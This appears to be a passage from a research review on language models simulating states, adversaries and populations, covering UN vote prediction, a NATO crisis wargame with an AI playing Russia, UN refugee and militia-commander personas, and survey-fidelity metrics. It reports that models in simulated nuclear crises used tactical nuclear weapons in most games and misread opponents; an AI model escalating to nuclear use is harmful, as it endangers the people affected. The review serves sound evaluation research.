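Step-by-step reasoning raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's score for every country. The score for Russia, for example, rose from 0.63 to 0.71. Such reasoning had made little difference on SimBench. A model may be able to work out a government's vote from its known interests and alliances, but it can't deduce what share of a population holds an opinion.

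The prompt's language affected some models' accuracy. With Russian prompts, the standard version of Kimi K2, a Chinese model, failed to identify any American "no" votes, but it did much better in English and French. DeepSeek V3.2 had nearly the same accuracy in all four languages tested. Nangia and colleagues couldn't rule out memorisation either, but a model that simply remembered the votes should be less sensitive to language.

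These results cover only five powerful countries. The October follow-up added ten elected members of the Council, with 19 to 31 drafts each. The models usually overestimated these members' support slightly, without the sharp split seen earlier between the Western countries and Russia and China. However, seven of the ten never voted against any of these drafts, so the test provides little evidence about whether models can predict opposition from smaller states.

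### The CSIS benchmark of recommendations

*Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) instead tested what models advise countries to do. The study came from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, and the data company Scale AI. Experts wrote 400 scenarios about "Actor A" and "Actor B", covering escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances. Replacing these labels with real countries produced 66,473 questions. In one scenario, a country has declared a border treaty void and can either accept the existing border or send troops into the disputed area.

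The benchmark first covered seven models from 2024. When the choice was between force and no force, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2 72B recommended force to the United States and Britain more than half the time. None of the seven did so for China, India or Russia. The scenarios weren't identical for every country, but the results were similar when the researchers kept only the scenarios that all five countries shared. CSIS's *Asking AI How to Respond to a Foreign Policy Decision* covers eight models, all of which recommended more escalation to the United States, Britain and France than to China and Russia.

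This shows that the models advise countries differently, but not which advice is wrong. Jensen and colleagues say their benchmark has no ground truth, because experts can reasonably disagree about what a country should do. The Security Council test does have one, because it compares each simulated vote with the country's real vote.

A model's recommendation can also differ from its prediction. A model that advises Russia to accept a border treaty may still predict that Russia will send troops. A user who mistook the advice for a forecast could expect Russia to be much more cautious than the model would predict.

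Jensen and colleagues suggest giving the same scenarios to foreign-policy professionals. That would show whether experts also recommend force more readily to some countries than to others. To test predictions of Russia's behaviour, researchers would still need real cases in which Russia had to choose.

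## An AI playing Russia in a NATO crisis exercise

Military planners use wargames to anticipate how Russia would act in a crisis, with a "red team" of specialists playing the adversary. Specialists are scarce and expensive, and AI models have begun to take their place. Turn Zero's *Adapt the Doctrine, Not Just the Kit* (2026), an article by a wargaming practitioner, describes it as fairly normal now for a model to play a "decent (not perfect)" red team. *Red Teaming With AI At The Core Of Military Officer Education* (Garinet and Murphy, 2026) recommends AI-generated adversaries for training young officers.

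In November 2025, the National Security Institute at George Mason University tested whether an off-the-shelf model could play Russia credibly. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes the exercise and what its reviewers thought.

### How the exercise worked

Fifteen defence attachés (officers posted to embassies) and senior military representatives from 12 NATO countries played the alliance. In the scenario, Russia has anchored a drilling platform near the Norwegian archipelago of Svalbard, inside the zone where Norway controls the natural resources. Russia's Northern Fleet is escorting the platform, and NATO has to decide whether this is a commercial venture or a military encroachment.

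In each of the game's five turns, the attachés had 30 minutes to agree on a response by majority. If they failed, the alliance did nothing, although each country could still act alone. The model produced one Russian decision per turn. Wolfe calls the model "ChatGPT 4.0", which probably means GPT-4 or GPT-4o. A gamemaster checked its output for obvious errors but did not rewrite it.

The institute's prompt assigned weights to the parts of the Russian state and gave the Putin regime the largest. The weights could change only slightly during the game. For example, the Ministry of Defence's weight rose by 0.1 if NATO used force. The prompt also included a penalty for escalation, which averaged the risks of NATO retaliation, Chinese disapproval and instability at home.

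### What the reviewers found

The attachés and four outside specialists on Russia assessed the model's play and found it credible that Russia would keep up the pressure while staying below the threshold of open conflict. When Norway tried to board the platform, the model sent armed coast guard vessels to block the way, protested to the UN Security Council and banned exports of Arctic crude oil. It also released staged footage that made the boarding look like aggression, and ordered underwater operations that Russia could deny. In response, some attachés wanted to keep pushing, while others feared that NATO would lose the public argument.

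The details were less reliable. The model declared a "Scientific Safety Zone" around the platform and cited a 1974 convention on safety at sea, but the Latvian attaché pointed out that the convention doesn't provide for such zones. The model also offered Poland better terms for liquefied natural gas, which Russia doesn't export to Poland.

The reviewers found little of the volatility they associate with Russia. The model never made a nuclear threat, never had Putin contact another leader directly and never reacted out of proportion. One specialist compared Russia's usual approach to a repeated game of chicken, which the reviewers hardly saw in the exercise. Specialists also said Russian leaders often care more about avoiding humiliation than about material losses, and read hostility into well-meant Western actions. The simulated state also worked too smoothly, with no supply problems, corruption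 or distorted reports to superiors.

Some of the feedback is hard to reconcile. Wolfe reports that the model shifted its pressure between military, economic and other means in response to NATO, but also that participants sometimes felt it would have kept pressing regardless of what NATO did. The report gives no ratings or counts, so we can't tell how many reviewers held each view.

### Whether the prompt or the model made Russia cautious

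Wolfe suggests that the lack of volatility likely arose because the prompt's penalty encouraged caution and because language models tend to produce reasoned, consensus-style text. Wolfe also notes that the prompt named Putin but did not describe his tolerance for risk or how he makes decisions.

The penalty for risk could by itself be enough to make the model block the boarding rather than make a nuclear threat. Suppose the model scores each action by its benefit to Russia minus the average of the three risks. Blocking the boarding has a benefit of 5 and risks of 3, 1 and 2, so it scores 3. A nuclear threat has a benefit of 7 and risks of 8, 7 and 3, so it scores 1. Even a player who understood Putin perfectly would block the boarding if they followed these rules.

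The effect of the missing profile is harder to separate from the model's own tendencies. A model that already associated Putin with brinkmanship might have played him that way without being told to, so leaving out the profile matters most if the model plays a measured leader by default.

One game with one prompt can't distinguish these causes. A controlled version would replay the same NATO moves with four prompts: one with the penalty, one with a profile of Putin, one with both, and one with neither. If Russia stayed measured with neither, the model's default behavior would be enough to explain the result. If Russia became volatile without the penalty, the penalty had been restraining it. A human specialist could also play Russia under the original prompt, to show how much caution the scoring rules produce in someone who knows the country.

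Each version would need many runs. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) cites earlier research in which rewording a crisis prompt, or just running it again, changed models' decisions. Volatile behaviour is also occasional. If the real Russia would make a nuclear threat in 30% of crises like this one, a perfect simulation would contain no threat in 70% of games. Many runs are now practical, since Turn Zero says that practitioners can run a scenario thousands of times.

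Another possible cause is that nobody gave the model a clear goal. At one point it proposed a UN-hosted conference on the Arctic environment, which served no obvious Russian purpose. In League and Dawson's *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026), AI players acted out a border dispute between two nuclear powers, Red and Blue. The players avoided war, even after Red received extra tactical nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons only when the designers told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and say they can't yet separate the effect of the game's design from the effect of the model.

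*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that models don't always act with restraint. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 simulated nuclear crises against each other or themselves, and at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. On the paper's escalation scale, 450 marks the first use of tactical nuclear weapons and 1,000 is all-out nuclear war. GPT-5.2's typical peak was 175 in games without a deadline and 900 in games with one, but the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so the deadlines may not fully explain the difference. The prompts also described the leaders, one of them as tolerant of risk. The NATO exercise used an older model and included no such profile, so the restraint of its simulated Russia is weak evidence about how models play adversaries in general.

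### Outsiders as judges of realism

The reviewers' opinions were the only standard for judging how accurately the AI played Russia. Wolfe acknowledges that the reviewers stood in for actual Russian adversaries and that such behaviour is inherently difficult to validate. Recorded votes made validation much easier in the Security Council studies.

Reviewers would mistake a misconception they share with the model for realism. Suppose Western analysts believe that Russia prepares its legal arguments before it sends ships, when in fact its lawyers improvise them afterwards. A model that learned this mistake from the analysts' writing would play Russia that way, and reviewers who have read the same analysts would find the result convincing. Adding more reviewers with the same background wouldn't expose the mistake.

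The same reviewers made the criticisms, so these could be mistaken too. The criticism about nuclear threats is easier to check than the one about fear of humiliation, because nuclear threats are often public and researchers can count how often Russia made them in past crises. Outsiders have to infer a motive like fear of humiliation. The reviewers also knew they were assessing an AI, which may have made them quicker to find it too logical.

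A blind test would help with both problems. Reviewers could rate the plausibility of the model's moves, a human red team's moves and disguised real Russian decisions, all mixed together. If they rated the real decisions as implausible, their picture of Russia would be wrong.

Researchers can check simulations against historical records instead of relying on anyone's sense of what is plausible. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), which simulates a dispute over Greenland, compares models' actions with how states behaved in territorial disputes involving superpowers from 1945 to 2015. This kind of comparison can show that a simulated Russia makes threats too rarely. It is less useful for judging motives, and a model's training data may include accounts of the same crises.

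The exercise also can't show whether the model simulates some countries less accurately than others, because it played only Russia. It might have portrayed Norway as just as calm and frictionless. The institute had people from 12 countries present who could have judged simulations of their own governments. For a fair comparison, outsiders would also have to judge those simulations, since insiders may be stricter.

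### Comparisons with human players

Another way to test a simulated player is to have people play the same game. In the best-known early study, *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024), 214 national security experts in 48 teams advised an American president during a crisis with China near Taiwan. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o then simulated similar teams. The researchers checked whether the models chose each of 21 possible actions about as often as people did. GPT-3.5 matched the experts on 16 actions, GPT-4 on 10 and GPT-4o on 9.

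The models could also be more aggressive than human teams. Among human teams that had made a de-escalatory first move, 65% chose aggressive actions in the second, compared with 86% for GPT-4o.

Two other results are relevant to the NATO exercise. The simulated advisers hardly ever disagreed, even when the prompt stressed that they had to discuss their options. The simulated Russian state similarly worked without friction. Describing every player as a strict pacifist or an aggressive sociopath did not significantly change the decisions. Wolfe recommends a detailed profile of the leader for future games, but if "ChatGPT 4.0" was one of these models, a profile might not have changed its decisions. A profile of one powerful leader could still work better than labels for a whole team.

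*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and ChatGPT 5.2, with students at American universities. The students played governments and organisations in four crises, choosing from fixed lists of actions. In the first round, the models made the same choice as the students 25 to 54% of the time. In the second, agreement fell to 16 to 33%. It was lowest in a simulation about the Arctic, where Russia was one of five players.

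The drop in agreement between rounds may exaggerate how quickly models and people diverge. The simulation with the highest agreement, about a wildfire, had no second round. The students also discussed the first round's results before choosing again, while the published prompt asked the models for both rounds in one answer.

When the models explained their choices, they mostly wrote about stability and cooperation and seldom reasoned as adversaries. The NATO reviewers saw something similar, though these models had no escalation penalty in their prompt. But each model chose for all the players in a crisis at once, which may have steered it toward outcomes that suited everyone.

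Models may be better at predicting how a change in circumstances affects people's decisions. *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) repeated three experiments on hawkish biases with GPT-4o. One tested whether people see hostile intent behind a damaging military event, and another whether they value a proposal less when it comes from an adversary. Some participants decided alone, some in groups of equals and some in groups with a leader and advisers. The simulated effects had the same direction as the human effects in all three individual experiments and in five of six group comparisons, although their size could be wrong.

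By this standard, a simulated Russia might help planners learn whether a boarding raises or lowers the risk of escalation, even if it estimates the level of risk poorly. But nobody has shown that simulations of Russian leaders meet this standard.

Cohen (2026), in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, doubts that models will ever replace human players, who hold grudges, forget things and play for survival. These traits make a game more human, but an American student or officer who plays Russia brings American grudges to it. If a model plays Russia as these players do, that shows it can replace them, but not whether the model or the players act like the Kremlin.

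### Planning against an opponent who is too rational

If the reviewers are right about Russia, a plan that works against the simulated version could fail badly against the real one. Suppose NATO gains 10 points by boarding the platform if Russia responds in a measured way, but loses 100 if Russia fires on the boarding party. Staying away scores 0. With a probability p that Russia fires, boarding is worth on average:

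10(1 − p) − 100p

This is positive as long as p is below 1/11, or about 9%. If the simulated probability is 2%, boarding appears to gain 7.8 points on average. If the real probability is 15%, boarding loses 6.5 points on average. The simulation can be right about Russia's most likely response in both cases and still lead NATO to the wrong decision, because most of the potential loss comes from the rare response.

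Gemini made this mistake near the deadline of one of Payne's games. It observed that GPT-5.2 often failed to follow through on its threats, and predicted a conventional attack. GPT-5.2 instead chose a large nuclear campaign, and a random accident built into the game escalated it to all-out nuclear war. GPT-5.2 made similar errors, tending to expect more restraint from its opponents than they showed. Claude often went further than it had announced, and GPT-5.2 attributed this to poor self-control when it was deliberate.

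An overly rational opponent also gives officers the wrong practice. The attachés dealt with legal claims and staged footage, but not with a sudden nuclear threat or a call from Putin to one of their leaders. Because the simulated Russia escalated step by step, the attachés could learn to expect a warning before anything drastic happened.

Making the simulated Russia more volatile could also mislead NATO. If the real probability of Russia opening fire is 2% and a revised simulation puts it at 15%, NATO would decide not to board the platform when boarding was the better choice. Outsiders who overestimate Russia's volatility would probably find that simulation more realistic than an accurate one.

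Matlin (2026) argues in *Position* that wargames based on language models should not inform military planning without a safety case, a documented argument that others can audit. Until one exists, Matlin would use such games to look for weaknesses in AI systems that influence decisions. Planners who use them for planning anyway could run each plan against both a measured and a volatile Russia. If boarding is the better choice against only one, they need better evidence about the real Russia before deciding.

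## A simulated refugee and a simulated militia commander

*Does the United Nations need agents?* (Albrecht, 2025) describes a pilot in which the United Nations University's Centre for Policy Research, a think tank within the UN, simulated two people from the war in Sudan. "Amina" is a refugee in Chad, and "Abdalla" is a commander in the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), the paramilitary group fighting Sudan's army. Albrecht compared Amina's answers with surveys of refugees, but he assessed Abdalla only by reading a conversation. In the NATO exercise, outside specialists at least assessed how the model played Russia.

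### How the personas worked

Amina is a middle-aged woman in Metche, a camp that mostly houses Masalit people who fled Darfur. Abdalla leads an RSF unit near El Geneina, in the part of Darfur that many of the camp's residents fled. Both are talking video avatars that run on an OpenAI model. *The UN Has Created AI-Generated Refugees* (People of Color in Tech, 2025) identifies the model as GPT-4o mini.

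For each persona, an AI agent gathered several dozen surveys, reports and articles, and a similar number of cultural items such as folklore, religious texts, local news and posts from diaspora forums. When a user asks a question, the system finds relevant passages in that persona's collection and the model answers in character. Few people in Darfur can get online, partly because combatants have destroyed the telephone and internet networks, so the online material comes largely from nearby towns and Sudanese people abroad.

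The pilot explored three uses: quick surveys where real ones would be slow or dangerous, practice for negotiators, and trial dialogues between simulated communities. Albrecht also suggests that Amina's answers could help aid agencies make a case to donors at short notice.

### What counted as a correct answer

Albrecht put 20 questions to Amina from four surveys that were not in its document collection. The persona answered 16 correctly, or 80%. With so few questions, the true rate could be quite different. Wilson's method, which suits small samples, gives this 95% interval for a share p of n questions, with z = 1.96:

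(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

For p = 0.8 and n = 20, the interval runs from about 58% to 92%. Even this range assumes that the 20 questions were independent, but in at least three pairs, both questions relied on the same survey figure. For example, two questions relied on the finding that 90% of the refugees were women and children.

An answer was scored as correct if it matched the most common answer in the survey. Amina said it had borrowed money, as had 58% of real respondents, so its answer was correct. That rule is reasonable for one character, but a survey has to estimate how many people borrow. If an agency questioned 100 copies of Amina and all said yes, it would overestimate borrowing by 42 percentage points, even though each answer would be scored as correct.

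The marking was also generous in places. One question was which of four dangers Amina had met on the way to Chad. The persona named three, including physical assault, the most common, and received the point.

These were the four errors:

| Question | Survey result | Amina's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Do you have anaemia? | Over 80% do | No diagnosis |
| Are you vaccinated against measles? | 96.4% are | Not sure |
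| Have you received an education? | 77% of women have not | Yes, some schooling |
| Did your children attend school in Sudan in 2023? | 54% of households said no | Yes |

All four were among the test's 12 yes-or-no questions. The most common survey answer was "yes" for ten of the 12. Amina answered yes ten times and was unsure twice, which gave it eight correct answers. Someone who knew nothing about Sudan could have scored ten by answering yes every time.

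Amina got all eight of the other questions right, but some were easy to guess. On two of them, the correct answer was the bleakest one, such as protection and education assistance being "severely lacking for most refugees". Albrecht did not ask the model the same questions without the document collection, so the test can't show whether the collection improved the answers.

Some of the marking may have been too harsh. People can have anaemia without knowing it, so a real refugee might well have given Amina's answer. Two of the surveys date from 2021, before the current war began. Seven of the questions came from these surveys, and three of the four errors were on those questions. The surveys describe refugees who were already in Chad, and the people who came later may differ. Albrecht calls the test preliminary and warns that the personas may answer differently if someone repeats a question.

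### A commander judged by one conversation

Albrecht tested Abdalla in a simulated negotiation over aid convoys to El Fasher, a city in Darfur. The paper reports ten exchanges, but the published text contains five remarks by the negotiator and five replies.

Abdalla asks for route plans, then calls military escorts "essential". The negotiator proposes monitoring by community representatives with no military presence, and Abdalla accepts this as pragmatic, without asking for anything in return. When the negotiator asks for UN monitors at inspection points, Abdalla hesitates and suggests joint teams of RSF personnel and neutral observers.

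Albrecht considers this balance of resistance and cooperation typical of armed groups, and says the conversation revealed possible openings for aid. But he doesn't compare the conversation with a record of what any RSF commander said or did in a negotiation. It shows that the model can write plausible dialogue for a commander, which is weak evidence of how a real commander would bargain.

An exchange with a journalist gives more reason for doubt. 404 Media's *The UN Made AI-Generated Refugees* reports that its journalist asked Abdalla in July 2025 whether the RSF was committing genocide. The persona replied that the group faced serious allegations of genocide, including systematic killings and mass rapes, and that these acts reflected a pattern of violence meant to terrorise civilians.

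By contrast, Citizen Digital's *The war in Sudan* quotes the spokesman of Tasis, an alliance aligned with the RSF, denying alleged abuses in El Fasher. He called many of the videos fabricated and said that his forces had evacuated nearly 800,000 civilians. Abdalla's answer is probably closer to the truth about the RSF, but it is a poor simulation of an RSF commander, a case of misportrayal in which the persona described the group as its critics do.

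A spokesman's denial isn't ideal ground truth either, because a local commander may speak differently in private. In a study of the war, el Obeid (2026) points out that propaganda from both the army and the RSF makes it hard to tell real information from false. A persona built from RSF statements might reproduce the group's propaganda and still be wrong about what a commander would accept in return for letting a convoy through.

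Albrecht also had the two personas discuss what would improve life in the region. They agreed on food, clean water, healthcare and schooling, although Amina added that Abdalla's words needed to lead to action. Albrecht calls the points of agreement surprising and suggests they might be common ground for real communities.

The agreement could be explained just as well by both personas running on the same model. The simulated advisers in the Taiwan wargame also hardly ever disagreed, and here both personas even say "ya" and "mhmm". Amina told 404 Media that it had fled El Geneina, near where Abdalla's unit operates. A real refugee from that city might have wanted to talk about who drove her out before discussing schools with one of the force's commanders. A mediator who used this dialogue to plan a meeting could badly underestimate how hard the real conversation would be.

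### The party that was harder to check

Amina was tested numerically because aid agencies regularly survey refugees. Albrecht notes that ethical and security barriers make research with active combatants difficult. A simulation is therefore easiest to check where it is least needed, since agencies can ask refugees directly. Negotiators have far fewer ways to learn what a commander thinks, so they have more use for a simulation but are less likely to notice its mistakes.

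Mistakes about the commander may also do more harm. If an agency relies on Amina and sends the wrong supplies, people in the camp can complain, and the next survey may reveal the problem. But suppose a negotiator practises with Abdalla and concludes that a firm appeal to neutrality is enough to make a commander drop the demand for escorts. A real commander might respond by ending the talks, or might agree and later stop the convoy, putting the drivers in danger because of an error that nobody had measured.

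Making the persona too hostile could be as serious an error, because an agency might give up on a convoy that a real commander would have let through.

Events in El Fasher show how much can depend on judging the RSF correctly. The RSF captured the city some months after the pilot, and a UN fact-finding mission later concluded that the RSF's abuses against the Zaghawa and Fur there showed genocidal intent, according to JURIST's *UN finds evidence of acts of genocide committed by RSF against civilians*. Abdalla's polite replies may still have been realistic, because a commander can promise to protect civilians and then have them killed. A persona could therefore imitate a commander's words accurately and still mislead a negotiator about what would happen next.

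### Whether a simulation is better than no data

Albrecht defends the personas mainly by comparing them with the alternatives. In a war zone or an outbreak, a survey may be impossible, and he argues that simulated answers may then be better than none. Ordinary surveys also have faults, since interpreters are often untrained and refugees may tell aid workers whatever seems likely to bring help. He makes a similar case for Abdalla, because negotiators otherwise practise with colleagues who may understand an armed group poorly, or rely on outdated reports.

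He suggests using the personas to prepare a questionnaire or double-check odd results, and doesn't claim that they should replace surveys where surveys are possible. He warns that a wrong model of a commander's psychology could lead negotiators to take counterproductive approaches.

However, agencies usually know something about similar people, such as the average for all refugees in the country, so they seldom have to choose between a simulation and complete ignorance. *When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, 2026) tested three leading models against ten surveys from the United States and Canada. The simulated answers for particular groups were less accurate than giving every group the survey's average answer. Accuracy was worse for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and on some questions the models erased real differences in access to services. Refugees in Chad differ much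 more from the typical author of online text than any of these groups do.

Even an average requires a survey, and sometimes nobody has done one. The simulation might then be the best evidence available, but nobody could tell whether it was. If Amina's answers only help to draft a questionnaire, real respondents will soon expose the mistakes. Albrecht's argument is strongest when no survey can follow, but mistakes also last longest then, because there are no real respondents to expose them.

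A few real answers can make simulated ones much more accurate. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2026) found that simulated answers alone had a bias of 24 to 86% on questions about nutrition, politics and economics. Correcting them with human answers reduced the bias to below 5% and made a survey as informative as one with up to 14% more respondents. That is a modest gain for an agency that can already reach some people, and an agency that can't reach anybody has no human answers to correct with.

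The pilot didn't include role-play by colleagues, so it is still unknown how the two methods compare. An inaccurate Abdalla could help trainees practise staying calm or keeping to an agenda, since neither depends on an accurate picture of the RSF's real limits. Trainees know that a colleague playing a commander is guessing, but it is easier to forget that a fluent avatar's answers are guesses too. Albrecht himself warns that realistic avatars can blur the line between real and virtual.

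### Objections and approval rights

In May 2025, the university presented the personas to aid workers, mediators and development specialists at a workshop. Albrecht (2025) reports in *The role of AI Agents in humanitarian action* that participants had "profound concerns". One asked why anyone would present refugees as AI creations when millions of real refugees can tell their own stories. Others feared that the personas would reinforce biases or "sanitize or downplay real human suffering". But participants also saw promise in letting aid workers use the personas to examine their own assumptions before meeting a community.

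The objection that refugees can speak for themselves would apply even if Amina were perfectly accurate. Albrecht accepts much of this objection in another essay, *AI Agents in Global Governance* (2025), where he calls participation a right and says that communities must be able to opt out. According to *The UN Made AI-Generated Refugees*, he said he wasn't proposing the personas as solutions for the UN, and compared the project to a straw man that people attack to find its weaknesses.

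His paper recommends that refugee-led organisations from Darfur review Amina, with the power to approve, change or even direct the system. They could catch mistakes that a 20-question test misses, such as an answer that no Masalit woman would give. But their approval wouldn't prove that Amina is accurate, because an organisation's leaders may know little about some of the people in a camp. They may also not feel free to refuse. *Power, governance, and accountability in humanitarian artificial intelligence* warns that people in crises often give information because their access to services depends on it. A group that relies on an agency for food may find it hard to reject that agency's software.

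It is much less clear who should approve Abdalla. If the RSF could edit the persona, it could train negotiators to expect whatever suited it. Refugees know what RSF fighters have done to them, but not necessarily what a commander would concede in private. People who have negotiated with the RSF or left it might be better judges, though each would know only part of the organisation.

### Later developments

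Albrecht has since co-founded Dublr, a company that builds simulated samples of citizens for governments. At a Carnegie Council panel in April 2026, he said that citizens should help calibrate the samples and that public institutions should guarantee their right to do so. Another panellist, Alexis Crews, asked how the samples would represent people whose languages the models don't cover. Albrecht replied that AI translation can bring in people who don't speak the majority language. His 2025 paper made an exception for local languages with little training text, which may well include Masalit.

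UN agencies have also begun a much larger test of simulated survey answers. In *Can AI help us hear communities more clearly and efficiently?*, MacLennan, Haupt and colleagues describe SimulacraBench, a competition that UNHCR, UNICEF, the World Bank, the UN Behavioural Science Group and Stanford University launched in August 2026. Teams submit programs that predict answers to four UN survey programmes. The organisers have never published these answers, so a model can't have memorised them. The surveys cover about 40,000 respondents in 14 countries, according to SimulacraBench's *Benchmarking AI's Ability to Augment Development Data* (2026). Development submissions closed on 13 November, and no results seem to be public yet.

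The scoring rewards honest uncertainty, so predictions made with 70% confidence should be right about 70% of the time. Amina's test penalized uncertainty by marking "not sure" as wrong. MacLennan and colleagues warn that a confident but wrong stand-in "launders a bad guess into an official-looking number" and may cause help to go to the wrong place.

The competition should give a much clearer picture of how well models can simulate people like Amina. It can't show how well they simulate Abdalla, because its data come from surveys of the people aid and development programmes serve. Albrecht recommends checking personas like his against the known behaviour and statements of real combatants. Aid agencies that have negotiated with the RSF may hold the best evidence in their notes, but publishing them could endanger their staff and future talks.

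## Measures of unequal fidelity and what each one misses

Even with good survey answers to check against, two reasonable measures can disagree about which group a model simulates worse. Suppose 80% of group A and 55% of group B support a proposal, and the model predicts 60% for both. The total variation distance is 0.20 for A and 0.05 for B, so the model seems worse for A. But a uniform guess of 50% would be off by 0.30 for A and 0.05 for B. On a scale where 0 means no better than that guess and 100 means a perfect prediction, the model scores 33 for A and 0 for B, so it seems worse for B.

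The distance matters to anyone who needs to know how many people in group A will refuse, because the model predicts 40 refusals in a hundred instead of 20. The relative score shows whether the model predicts a group's answers better than a blind guess would, and for group B it did not. Hu and colleagues avoid this particular reversal in SimBench by dividing by the blind guess's average distance over a whole dataset.

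Measuring only the distance between a model's answers and a group's makes the model look more accurate for groups that are evenly divided. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* put questions from a US census survey to 43 models and found that they favoured certain answer positions and labels, such as the letter "A". When the order of the answers was randomised, the models' responses became close to uniform, whatever their size or training data, so they seemed to represent evenly divided groups best.

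Researchers can also compare a model's accuracy with and without a demographic profile in the prompt. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) does this for ratings of offensive text, scoring both sets of model ratings against the group's real ratings. The difference between the two scores is positive if the profile brought the model's ratings closer to the group's and negative if it moved them further away.

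The distance formula may matter less than these choices. *Understanding Reliability in LLM-based Human Behavior Simulation* (2026) used total variation distance and three alternatives on a political task. All four measures showed the same trends as the detail in the profiles and the number of simulated people changed. The paper did not test whether the four measures would rank groups in the same order.

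The choice of measure can change how groups rank. In the experiments by Lutz and colleagues, simulated opinions were closest to real ones for Black personas and furthest for White personas. White Americans would therefore rank last in an audit of opinions, but non-binary people would rank last in an audit of how varied the self-descriptions were.

*Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) found that prompts that help a model match more individual respondents can worsen its match with the group's overall distribution of answers. If 60% of a group says yes, a model that answers yes for everyone is right 60% of the time. A model that answers yes for a random 60% of them and no for the rest is right only 52% of the time, but it reproduces the group's split exactly.

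### Accuracy, adaptability and structure

Measures computed for one group at a time can't show whether a model preserves the differences between groups. For example, groups A and B might really be 25 points apart while the model makes them identical. *Population Fidelity* (da Silva, Lukk and colleagues, September 2026) proposes a measure of whether a model preserves these differences.

They reused the survey data and prompts of Boelaert, Coavoux and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bias*. The data are World Values Survey answers from Australia, Germany, Mexico, Russia and the United States, collected between 1995 and 2018, about happiness, political ideology, religious attendance and trust in other people. About 27,000 respondents fall into 687 groups, defined by country, survey wave, sex, age, education, employment and marital status. The measure has three parts:

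1. Accuracy is one minus the average Wasserstein distance between each group's real and simulated answers, on a scale where the largest possible distance is 1.
2. Adaptability compares the amount of difference between groups. The researchers take the median distance between pairs of simulated groups and divide it by the median for the real groups. A ratio A below 1 means compression and one above 1 means exaggeration. The score is the smaller of A and 1 ÷ A, so halving and doubling the differences both score 0.5.
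3. Structure checks whether the right groups differ. It is the rank correlation between the real and simulated distances for all pairs of groups, with negative values counted as 0.

The combined score is the cube root of their product:

PFS = (accuracy × adaptability × structure)^(1/3)

High accuracy can't make up for a complete failure on either of the other parts, because a zero anywhere makes the whole score zero.

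Da Silva and colleagues illustrate this with three groups of equal size whose average attitudes are 4, 5 and 6 on a scale from 0 to 10. Each simulation below perfectly reproduces the distribution of attitudes in the whole population.

| Simulation | Accuracy | Adaptability | Structure | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives all three groups the same answers | 0.93 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pushes the groups further apart | 0.93 | 0.60 | 1 | 0.82 |
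| Swaps the second and third groups | 0.93 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

However, the measure can give a high score to a simulation that puts groups in the wrong order, because structure measures how far apart two groups are but not which one is higher. Suppose a fourth simulation swaps the first and third groups, so that the group with the lowest attitudes now has the highest. Every pair of groups is still the correct distance apart, so adaptability and structure are both 1. Accuracy drops only to 0.87, and the combined score is 0.95, higher than that of the simulation that merely exaggerated.

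It also requires at least three groups. To use it on the dispute between the town and the farmers, someone would have to divide one side further, for example into older and younger farmers.

### What the measure found

Da Silva and colleagues applied it to 164 combinations of model variant, question and method of collecting answers. Most of the models were open, with 2 to 31 billion parameters, and some had extra training. The newest commercial model was OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. Median accuracy was 0.83 and median structure was 0.06. Structure was the weakest of the three parts in 159 of the combinations.

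High accuracy is poor evidence that a model can tell groups apart, because a method that ignores the groups can also reach an accuracy of 0.83. Giving every group the average answer of all the groups matched or beat the models' accuracy in 157 of the 164 combinations. In 52 of them, the model's error was more than twice the error from using the average. The comparison is a little unfair to the models, because the average came from the real survey and a user without a survey wouldn't have it.

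The low structure scores should also be read with caution. Groups average about 39 respondents, and some have as few as 20, so part of the difference between two groups in the human data is chance. Even a second survey of the same populations wouldn't score 1. Knowing what score it would get would help, and other researchers have begun to report such comparisons. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* found that party explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation in simulated answers as in real ones, and gave the range of the same ratio between two human samples. GPT-6.1 Sol was the most extreme of its three models.

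Chance doesn't explain everything, because under the formula, GPT-5.6 Terra's combined score of 0.726 on religious attendance requires a structure score of at least 0.38. Its scores on the other three questions were only 0.27 to 0.42.

Da Silva and colleagues also compared Terra with archived answers from GPT-3 within separate demographic groups, such as women or retired people. Terra had better structure in 109 of 120 comparisons, but its average answers were closer to the real ones in only 54. An evaluation based only on averages would have missed most of this improvement.

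Applying the same calculation within a group can reveal problems that the group's average hides. The models matched students' average answers about as well as the whole population's. But the combined score among students, which depends on differences such as those between German and Mexican students, was 0.171, compared with 0.274 among retired people. The students' score is based on relatively few groups.

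### How one simulation can both compress and exaggerate

Excluding an older model kept for reference, 52 combinations used models as released. Of these, 43 made the groups too similar and nine made them too different. All nine involved religious attendance or trust, and only one had a structure score above 0.1, so models that exaggerated group differences mostly separated the wrong groups.

*When Synthetic Users Fail* seems to contradict this. It also used the World Values Survey, and found that country explained too much of the variation on nearly every question for both Claude models and the larger Llama. But it tested different models and used a different measure, and the difference in measure alone could produce the contradiction.

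Suppose the average answers of two equally large countries are really one point apart, and the standard deviation within each is one point. Country then explains 20% of the variation. A model puts the averages only half a point apart, but it also shrinks the standard deviation within each country to a quarter of a point. Country now explains 50% of the variation, which looks like exaggeration, while the adaptability ratio is about 0.5, which means compression. Both measures are correct, because the model shrinks the gap between the countries but shrinks the differences within them even more.

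The results also depend on how researchers collect the answers. Da Silva and colleagues found that the choice between sampling full answers and reading the probabilities of the answer options affected adaptability more than the other parts. They advise comparing compression and exaggeration only between results collected in the same way.

### Training on German and Mexican survey answers

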